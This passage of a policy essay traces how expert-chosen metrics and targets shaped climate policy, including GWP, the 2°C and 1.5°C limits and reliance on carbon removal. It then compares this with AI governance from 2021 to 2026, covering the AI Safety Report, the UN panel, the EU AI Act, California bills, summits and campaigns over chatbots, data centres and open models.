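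The IPCC now recommends no particular metric, because the right choice depends on the purpose. It still uses the 100-year values to state total emissions in its own report, and countries do the same under the rules of the Paris Agreement. Scientists offered the 100-year period without endorsing it, and it has been the standard for almost thirty years.

Critics think the standard 100-year metric conceals how much governments could achieve soon by cutting methane. The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, in *Current methods for measuring the impacts of greenhouse gas emissions* (2023), reports that sectors dominated by methane will cause twice as large a share of mid-century warming as the usual accounts suggest. Oeko-Institut's *Metrics for methane emissions* defends the 100-year metric against the 20-year one. Under a shorter period, a country could claim a large success on methane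 while still emitting carbon dioxide that will warm the planet for centuries.

A newer metric, GWP*, follows temperature more closely by counting mainly changes in methane emissions. In Collins and Frame's example, a new source of one tonne of methane a year counts as 108 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year for its first 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. An old cattle herd in a rich country would therefore count for a sixteenth as much as an identical new herd in a poor one. This fairly describes how much each herd will add to warming from now on, but it treats the warming the old herd has already caused as a baseline. Collins and Frame acknowledge that people have raised questions of equity, and place them outside physical science because they concern how people use a metric. The arithmetic doesn't involve equity, but a government that adopts GWP* also adopts a way to divide the effort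 of cutting emissions between countries.

### From 2°C to 1.5°C

In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years, but he admitted that this was a deeply unsatisfactory way to set a standard. In 1990 an international advisory group described 2°C as a limit beyond which the risk of grave damage to ecosystems would rise rapidly. Germany's scientific advisers on global change argued for a similar limit in 1995, and the European Union's environment ministers adopted 2°C the following year.

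The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 cited "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C, and governments formally adopted the goal at Cancún in 2010, although the IPCC had never recommended it. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues write in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (2016) that no scientific assessment had clearly justified 2°C as a safe level of warming. Scientists can estimate how many people a given rise in sea level would displace, but whether that number is acceptable is a political judgement, and the accord attributed a judgement of this kind to science.

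The Alliance of Small Island States, whose members include countries only a few metres above the sea, disputed the judgement and campaigned for a limit of 1.5°C under the slogan "1.5 to stay alive". At Cancún it obtained a promise that governments would review the 2°C goal. The experts in the review reported in 2015 that 2°C was not a safe limit. At the Paris conference that December, Tony de Brum, the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, led a coalition that came to include the European Union and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits governments to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

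In this case politicians set the lower goal before scientists had published many studies of how to meet it, so governments asked the IPCC for a special report, which appeared in 2018. Countries with tiny emissions and few climate modellers had changed the main target of climate policy. The existing target helped them because it was a single number, which let them make a precise demand.

The islanders changed the number but still set a limit on average global temperature. The geographer Mike Hulme criticises the thinking behind such measures in *Reducing the Future to Climate* (2011). Models can project the climate decades ahead, but nobody can project politics, wealth or technology nearly as well. Hulme argues that people therefore judge the future by climate alone, which he calls climate reductionism. Bangladesh shows what this leaves out. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people there in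 1970. By 2007 the country had built shelters and a warning system, and Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed about 3,400. A temperature target doesn't reflect that improvement, but it does track the warming that emissions cause, and shelters cannot stop the sea from rising.

### Models that relied on removing carbon later

Governments used integrated assessment models to find out how the world could meet a temperature target. These models combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate, and many of them calculate the cheapest way to reach a goal. In the 2000s, modellers added bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Power stations burn crops that absorbed carbon dioxide as they grew, and operators capture the gas and bury it. In theory, this produces electricity and removes carbon from the air.

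A climate model that minimises cost will usually postpone some emissions cuts if it can. Suppose it discounts future costs by 5 percent a year, and removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $300 in 60 years. The removal costs 300 ÷ 1.05^60, or about $16, in today's terms. The model will select it over a measure that would cut a tonne now for $50, even though nobody has yet shown that removal will work on the necessary scale.

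Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, describe how this assumption entered the IPCC's work. In 2007 experts met to choose standard pathways for the next assessment. They disagreed over whether the lowest should reach 2.9 or 2.6 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. The only modelling group that had produced the 2.6 pathway doubted that it was feasible. Several participants replied that leaving it out would itself prescribe policy, since nobody would assess that future.

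A special committee examined the pathway's logic and calculations, and other modelling teams reproduced it, though every version depended on BECCS. The pathway then joined the set. Earlier IPCC scenarios had started from plausible social change. The committee judged this one on technical soundness, so it did not have to ask whether people would accept energy crops across huge areas of land.

Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) became close to standard in scenarios that keep warming below 2°C. *Betting on negative emissions* (Fuss, Canadell and colleagues, 2014) counted 116 scenarios in the IPCC's fifth assessment that were likely to stay below that limit, and 101 of them (87 percent) relied on removing carbon from the air. *Duality in climate science* (Anderson, 2015) used a looser test, at least an even chance of staying below 2°C, and found large-scale removal in 344 of 400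 scenarios (86 percent).

Beck and Mahony call the effect "world-making". The low pathway made 2°C look achievable, which encouraged governments to keep that goal at Paris. It also turned a speculative technology into a policy option, moved costs from present generations to future ones, and required less of today's high emitters. Because a carbon price drove most of the models, changes in behaviour and in how societies work got little attention.

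It is harder to show that governments cut emissions less because of the models. Emissions had been rising for decades before anyone modelled bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), and Beck and Mahony trace how the idea spread but do not establish what policy would have been without it. Modellers included BECCS partly because the European Union had been asking them about very low emissions. Leaving it out might have narrowed the debate more, by making the 2°C target look impossible.

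Other modellers later widened the range of options. *A low energy demand scenario* (Grubler, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) described a route to 1.5°C without BECCS, in which people live well on much less energy. The IPCC featured it in that year's special report. Even so, every pathway in the report that kept to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot included some carbon removal, for example by planting forests.

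### Adaptation, damage and fossil fuel supply

Three subjects that fitted the accounting badly were slow to enter the negotiations. One was adaptation, or adjusting to the warming that happens. Pielke, Prins and colleagues (2007), in *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*, argued that advocates of emission cuts had treated it as a distraction or a form of surrender. Governments agreed on a general framework for adaptation in 2010 and a global goal in 2015, but adopted a first set of indicators for the goal only in November 2025. Part of the difficulty is that adaptation has no common unit like the tonne used for emissions. A sea wall in Rotterdam and a drought-resistant crop in Niger protect different things, so their benefits cannot be added together.

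Small island states raised the issue of loss and damage, meaning harm that people can no longer avoid or adapt to, before there was a climate treaty. In 1991 Vanuatu proposed on their behalf that industrial countries pay into an insurance pool for victims of rising seas. Governments did not agree to create a loss and damage fund until 2022. The choice of metric can explain very little of this delay. Rich countries feared that they would have to pay compensation, and when the Paris conference recognised loss and damage, governments stated in the accompanying decision that this recognition provided no basis for liability.

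Governments took almost as long to address the supply of fossil fuels. National emissions accounts record carbon dioxide where the fuel is burned, so Norwegian oil used by a German driver counts towards Germany's total. A country can therefore meet its target while opening new oil fields for export. The Paris Agreement doesn't mention coal, oil or gas. Governments called for a "phasedown" of some coal power in 2021 and for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in 2023. The accounts made it easy to ignore supply, but oil-producing states had also opposed such language for decades, and under the consensus rule a few governments can block a decision.

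### The scientists who spread doubt

Other prominent scientists used their standing to argue against regulation altogether. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway follow a handful of American physicists, chiefly Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow. Most of them had gained influence through Cold War science, and none was a leading researcher on global warming. Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had overseen a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds.

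Seitz, Nierenberg and Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1989 it issued a report that attributed much of the observed warming to the sun, and its members briefed White House staff. They did not have to prove this explanation, because officials who believed that scientists were still arguing had a reason to wait, and reporters who wanted to be balanced quoted both sides. Oreskes and Conway conclude that the men acted mainly from conviction, because they saw environmental regulation as a step towards socialism.

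The case shows that a small group with prestige and access can help delay rules as well as shape them. How much delay the group caused is less certain. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy. Senators could hold that position while fully accepting the science. Nierenberg's son and two co-authors also dispute Oreskes's account of a 1983 academy report that Nierenberg chaired, arguing that the report reflected the views of its whole committee.

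### Who writes the assessments

Writing in the *Wall Street Journal* in June 1996, Seitz accused the IPCC of changing a chapter after governments had accepted it. The authors replied that they had made the changes in response to reviewers, as the rules required. In its next assessment the IPCC added review editors, who check that authors deal with comments properly. The IPCC's elaborate procedures are partly a defence against such attacks.

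They also date from an early decision to stay out of negotiations. Beck and Mahony recount that the IPCC helped draft elements of a climate treaty between 1988 and 1990. Some members feared that this would damage its scientific credibility, and developing countries feared having little influence in a forum where science and politics were so close. The IPCC gave up the task and resolved that its work would be relevant to policy but would never prescribe it.

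Governments and other organisations now nominate experts, and an elected bureau selects the authors by expertise, region, gender and discipline. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that the authors settle disagreements through repeated discussion instead of votes and use standard terms for any remaining uncertainty. The authors are responsible for the chapters, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

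Line-by-line approval makes it hard for a government to disown the findings later, since all the governments, from Saudi Arabia to the Marshall Islands, have agreed to the same sentences. But it also gives each of them a chance to remove something. In 2014 governments cut a summary's graphs of emissions sorted by countries' income, which some feared would affect which countries had to do more. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters, but they can't always stop governments from cutting true statements.

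Neither of the two international assessments of AI gives governments this power.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Governments and organisations nominate authors, and a bureau selects them | The chair leads a writing team, with advisers whom over 30 countries and organisations nominated | The General Assembly appoints 40 members for three years |
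| Final say on the text | Authors for the chapters, governments for the summary | The chair and the writing team | The panel |
| Subject | Physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts across seven domains |
| Policy recommendations | None | None | None |

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The countries' nominees gave only technical feedback, and Bengio, as chair, had "ultimate responsibility". This gave him a more central role than any IPCC chair has. But the contributors did not all share his views. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, both dispute the usual warnings about superintelligence. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft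 and OpenAI reviewed the draft. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who had led the writing of California's report, were also in the writing group, so the two reports are not independent sources of advice.

For this edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept labour market impacts and threats to human autonomy. They explain that a narrower report would complement the UN panel's work.

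The United Nations established that panel in August 2025. Its members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. The panel's mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" closely follows the IPCC's wording.

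The United Nations (2026) lists seven domains, including the economy, the environment, human rights and child safety. The panel also warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". Bengio chaired a report that left out bias and the environment and, five months later, co-chaired this one, which included both. This suggests that a report's remit and the choice of colleagues affect its list of risks more than the chair's fame does.

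Bengio's influence may be clearer in how the reports describe the timing of regulation. Both refer to an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof may act too late. Two senior advisers to the Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sit on the UN panel, so the phrase could also have reached the panel through them. The panel's other 37 members had to agree broadly with the findings but did not have to endorse every point.

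Bommasani, who wrote before the UN created its panel, argues that AI has good reviews of evidence but no process for forming a scientific consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, run such a process. The conference could gather far more researchers than a panel of 40. However, he concedes that it depends heavily on industry funding. Many of those forming the consensus would also work for the companies that governments want to regulate.

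### How far the comparison holds

The history of the 100-year metric suggests that experts can narrow policy without meaning to. AI compute thresholds spread from one legal text to the next in much the same way.

The comparison between climate and AI metrics fails because only the climate metrics measure a common physical effect. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on global temperature whether it comes from a car in Texas or a steelworks in India, and scientists can check their estimates against measured temperatures. They can also calculate the errors in the standard metric. The IPCC reports that the 100-year value overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of four to five over the first 20 years. Nobody can make the same calculation for AI, because two models that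 took the same number of operations to train may differ greatly in what they can do and in who uses them. An engineered pathogen, a lost job and a biased loan refusal also have no common physical unit.

This makes it harder for people outside the expert group to use the compute threshold for their own ends. The small island states could ask for 1.5°C instead of 2°C because a lower limit on warming would protect them better. Clerks who fear for their jobs, however, would gain little from a lower compute threshold, because it would only make more developers test whether their models can help with weapons.

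## Where other framings won

Clerks who fear for their jobs can campaign for a different kind of law instead of a lower compute threshold. Several campaigns about AI have sought such laws, and some succeeded without help from the best-known company heads and scientists. These cases count against the idea that prominent voices set the categories of AI risk. How strongly they do so depends on who led the campaigns and on whether and how the usual list of weapons, cyberattack and loss of control changed.

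| Case | Who carried the rival framing | Institution | What happened to the catastrophic-risk categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 | Commission officials, rights groups, members of the European Parliament | EU legislature | They joined the law later |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Technology companies, investors, some academics and politicians | Governor's office | They returned a year later with weaker duties |
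| Paris and New Delhi summits | French, Indian and American governments | International summits | They lost their place as the main subject |
| Renamed institutes | British and American ministers | Government departments | They survived as "security" |
| Nudification apps and children's chatbots | Victims, parents, state attorneys general | Legislatures and courts | Separate rules grew up beside them |
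| Data centres | Residents, local organisers, candidates | Local ballots and elections | Separate rules grew up beside them |
| Open-weight models | Chip and AI companies, investors, researchers | Federal agencies | The list stayed, but one remedy became harder to adopt |

### A European law about uses

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it sorted AI systems by what people do with them. It wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to attach duties to "high-risk" uses in eight areas:

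- biometric identification
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and welfare benefits
- policing
- migration
- the courts and democratic processes

A company selling software that ranks job applicants would have to check its data for bias, keep records and let a person overrule the result, regardless of the amount of computing power behind the software.

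The proposal grew out of a 52-member expert group's ethics guidelines and a public consultation. Rights groups then pressed for wider bans, and the European Parliament added a duty for some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. None of this depended on warnings of catastrophe.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that the European Commission's documents from 2021 do not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the May statement on extinction. Kayser-Bril argues that company heads used future dangers to make present ones look small and so weaken the AI Act. He documents the change in vocabulary well but only infers the motive. National governments had already begun adding general-purpose models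 to the draft in 2021, and they agreed on a version within a week of ChatGPT's release. The final act includes rules on systemic risk alongside those on high-risk uses.

The original framing has fared less well in the act's timetable. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The main duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. As a result, rejected job applicants will wait longer for the act's protection than the Commission waited for powers over frontier models. The Commission justified the delay by citing unfinished technical standards and the burden on business, so worry about extinction does not explain it.

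### The veto of SB 1047

Hinton, Bengio and Musk all supported SB 1047. OpenAI was among its opponents, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Representative Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, fearing it would harm innovation.

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) argued, much as the Commission had in 2021, that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He said it would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, while a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He preferred to regulate "specific, known risks" and had signed more than a dozen such bills in the previous 30 days. Scott Wiener,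 who wrote the bill, told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms it covered, such as shutting down the electric grid.

Newsom did not reject catastrophe as a category. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a disaster before acting, and a year later he signed SB 53, which, like the bill he had vetoed, selects models by computing power and ignores most of the uses he had mentioned. If the size threshold had been his decisive objection, he would have had to veto SB 53 too. SB 53 changed the duties much more than the categories, dropping the ban on releasing dangerous models and the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models.

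The veto shows that famous supporters can lose, but they lost to other influential people. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, was one of the bill's best-known critics. Newsom then chose her to co-lead the working group whose report shaped SB 53.

### The later summits

In Paris in February 2025, France and India chaired the successor to the Bletchley and Seoul summits and called it the AI Action Summit. Its themes were public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States did not. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" because it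 paid too little attention to security risks and the speed of progress.

A year later, India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi moved further from Bletchley's subject. The government organised it around "people, planet and progress". Only one of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered skills, inclusion and access to computing power. Leading developers made voluntary commitments on tests in more languages and data on how people use AI, whereas the Seoul commitments had covered thresholds for severe risks.

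Governments shifted the summits' main focus from catastrophic risk to other subjects, but they had different priorities. France wanted investment and public-interest projects, India wanted poorer countries to benefit from the technology, and the United States wanted to beat China. The work started at Bletchley continued elsewhere, with Bengio's team still publishing its international report and national institutes still testing models.

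### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to study demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

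Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept the dangers that the company frameworks list first. The British change also excluded bias from the institute's work, which brought the institute closer to the frameworks.

The American body has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). President Trump has been campaigning to replace the term "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026) describes how the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter's use of "AI" while a technical failure had grounded every flight in the country.

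The government's list of dangers has barely changed with the new vocabulary. In October 2026 the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. President Biden's revoked order covered almost exactly the same dangers. Trump's adviser David Sacks had dismissed people with such worries as a "doomer industrial complex", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

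Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributes the reversal to models that find security flaws very quickly, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos. This new capability seems to have persuaded officials after three years of warnings had failed to. But Anthropic had built the model and was also one of the main sources of information about what it could do.

### Nudification apps and children's chatbots

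Nudification apps turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. The people who made this a political issue were mostly victims, including American schoolgirls whose classmates had circulated such images. They campaigned for the Take It Down Act with support from the first lady, Melania Trump, and it became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains.

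The European Union has gone further and banned the apps themselves. Members of the European Parliament pressed for a ban after people used Musk's chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children around the start of 2026. The ban took effect on 2 December as an addition to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. It applies regardless of how much computing power an app needs or whether the app could cause a catastrophe.

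Bereaved parents had a similar role in the rules on chatbots. Megan Garcia, the mother in the Florida lawsuit over her son's suicide, supported California's Senate Bill 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue the operator. The less famous campaigners thus obtained a stronger remedy than the one in SB 53, under which only the state's attorney general can seek penalties.

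Other officials have used laws that don't mention AI. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors. Hashim and Irwin report that the attorneys general followed the pattern of New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. Republicans have taken part too. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that in March 2026 lawmakers in several Republican states were pursuing AI bills over worries about children, jobs and privacy, although the White House wanted states to hold back.

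These measures did not change the catastrophic-risk categories. In autumn 2025 the same legislature and governor adopted both SB 53 and SB 243, so one subject did not have to displace the other.

### Lawmakers lose patience with company heads

By October 2026, members of both parties were complaining about how AI executives talk. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that even officials who favour AI wished AI company founders would stop talking about catastrophe and digital sentience and simply build safe products. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans".

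The complaints differed more than they seemed to. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, objected to the warnings themselves and wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, thought company heads were too willing to accept harm, and said the public cannot trust billionaires to keep it safe. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign on data centres, workers, children and the industry's political money.

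Administration officials more specifically resented that Amodei had attended the White House lunch in September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the government once its reviews were complete. The company's draft federal bill, which appeared the following week, added to the distrust.

Curi's reporting is good evidence that company heads had become poor advocates in Washington. It is weaker evidence that lawmakers had stopped believing in catastrophic risk, since Khanna wanted someone other than billionaires to deal with the danger. The public was also less dismissive than the senators. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites September polls in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 60 percent of the electorate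 thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

### Everyday harms as a route to public support

People can believe a warning without acting on it. Trippenbach and colleagues ran a message test to try to find out what would move people to act. In October 2025 the researchers wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four of the messages and chose the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average. This method forces people to choose, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them call everything important.

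Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, and existential risk scored lowest overall, although it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues want policies against catastrophic risk and do not regard extinction as a distraction. They recommend talking about jobs and children because a public that cares about AI for any reason may demand stronger regulation. If they are right, the everyday framing could help build support for policies against catastrophic risk.

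That last step is the least certain. The participants compared messages on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or called a representative. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Even voters who demand action over lost jobs may want a ban on layoffs rather than a rule on biological weapons. The test also took place before the hacking incidents and Coxon's post of 2026, which may have made the larger dangers feel less abstract.

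### Data centres and the midterm elections

None of the six themes concerned electricity bills or data centres, which became the most successful AI issue of the November 2026 elections. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters in ten states backed limits on data centres because of electricity costs, land use and local control. Stanciuc (2026) gives the overall result in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

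Local people used this framing, which has little to do with what a model can do, long before national politicians took it up. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) traces it partly to Black environmental organisers who had fought over utility costs and pollution for years. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, proposed ending a data centre sales tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, an organiser in El Paso told Ruddock (2026) that rural voters resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

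It is harder to say how much AI mattered to the congressional results, in which Democrats won at least 256 House seats and 55 in the Senate. WilmerHale describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits voters' anxiety about AI for the Democrats' victory. But *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5 percent of voters in one national poll named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, and concludes that AI mostly fed broader worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Technology and AI still ranked sixth among the subjects of Democratic advertising. Candidates sometimes raised catastrophic dangers as well as everyday ones, and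 one advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of extinction.

Cryptocurrency and AI companies spent $250 million on the election, but their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, while groups that favour AI safety rules did well. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less as a result. Many Republican candidates would have lost in a strong year for Democrats whoever funded them, so the losses are weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

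The first proposals after the election show how durable the older categories are. By 20 November Representative Lori Trahan had released a new version of the FRONTIER Act, which added AI systems that train their own more powerful successors as a category of catastrophic risk. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California had also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. Voters had complained about bills and jobs, and legislators responded in part with stricter rules on frontier models. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped for roughly this response, although new reports that AI was accelerating AI research are at least as likely to have caused it.

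Frontier laws may not satisfy voters. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue that the new majority will have to pass policies people notice in their daily lives, and that its members disagree about what those should be. Hashim thinks a moratorium on data centres or strict liability for developers is now at least possible in Congress. Either would add a control that frontier laws have so far left out.

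### The coalition for open-weight models

Supporters of open-weight models say the danger is a few companies controlling AI. They had an early success in July 2024, when a Commerce Department agency, after a public consultation, advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged companies to release open models.

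The argument sharpened in 2026 because Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weights model, matched the leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Sacks replied that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, worried that researchers would lose access to models they can take apart and study.

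The coalition has mostly changed which remedies governments consider. Its members accept that models can help attackers, but not that secrecy is the best defence. The AI Act takes a similar approach by exempting open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

The best-known supporters of this rival framing, Huang and Zuckerberg, are prominent voices themselves, and both run companies that stand to gain from wider access to models. Academics and start-ups have their own reasons to want that access and argued for it before Huang's letter, so the coalition doesn't serve only the two firms. But it would have much less access to the White House without Nvidia and Meta. If the coalition wins, control over models may spread while a few company heads keep their influence over the rules.

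The campaigns over nudification apps, chatbots and data centres are stronger counterexamples, because people with little standing in AI began them. Garcia had no company, laboratory or research record when she sued over her son's death. She and other parents still brought legislators a danger to regulate that was missing from both the extinction statement and the first company safety frameworks.
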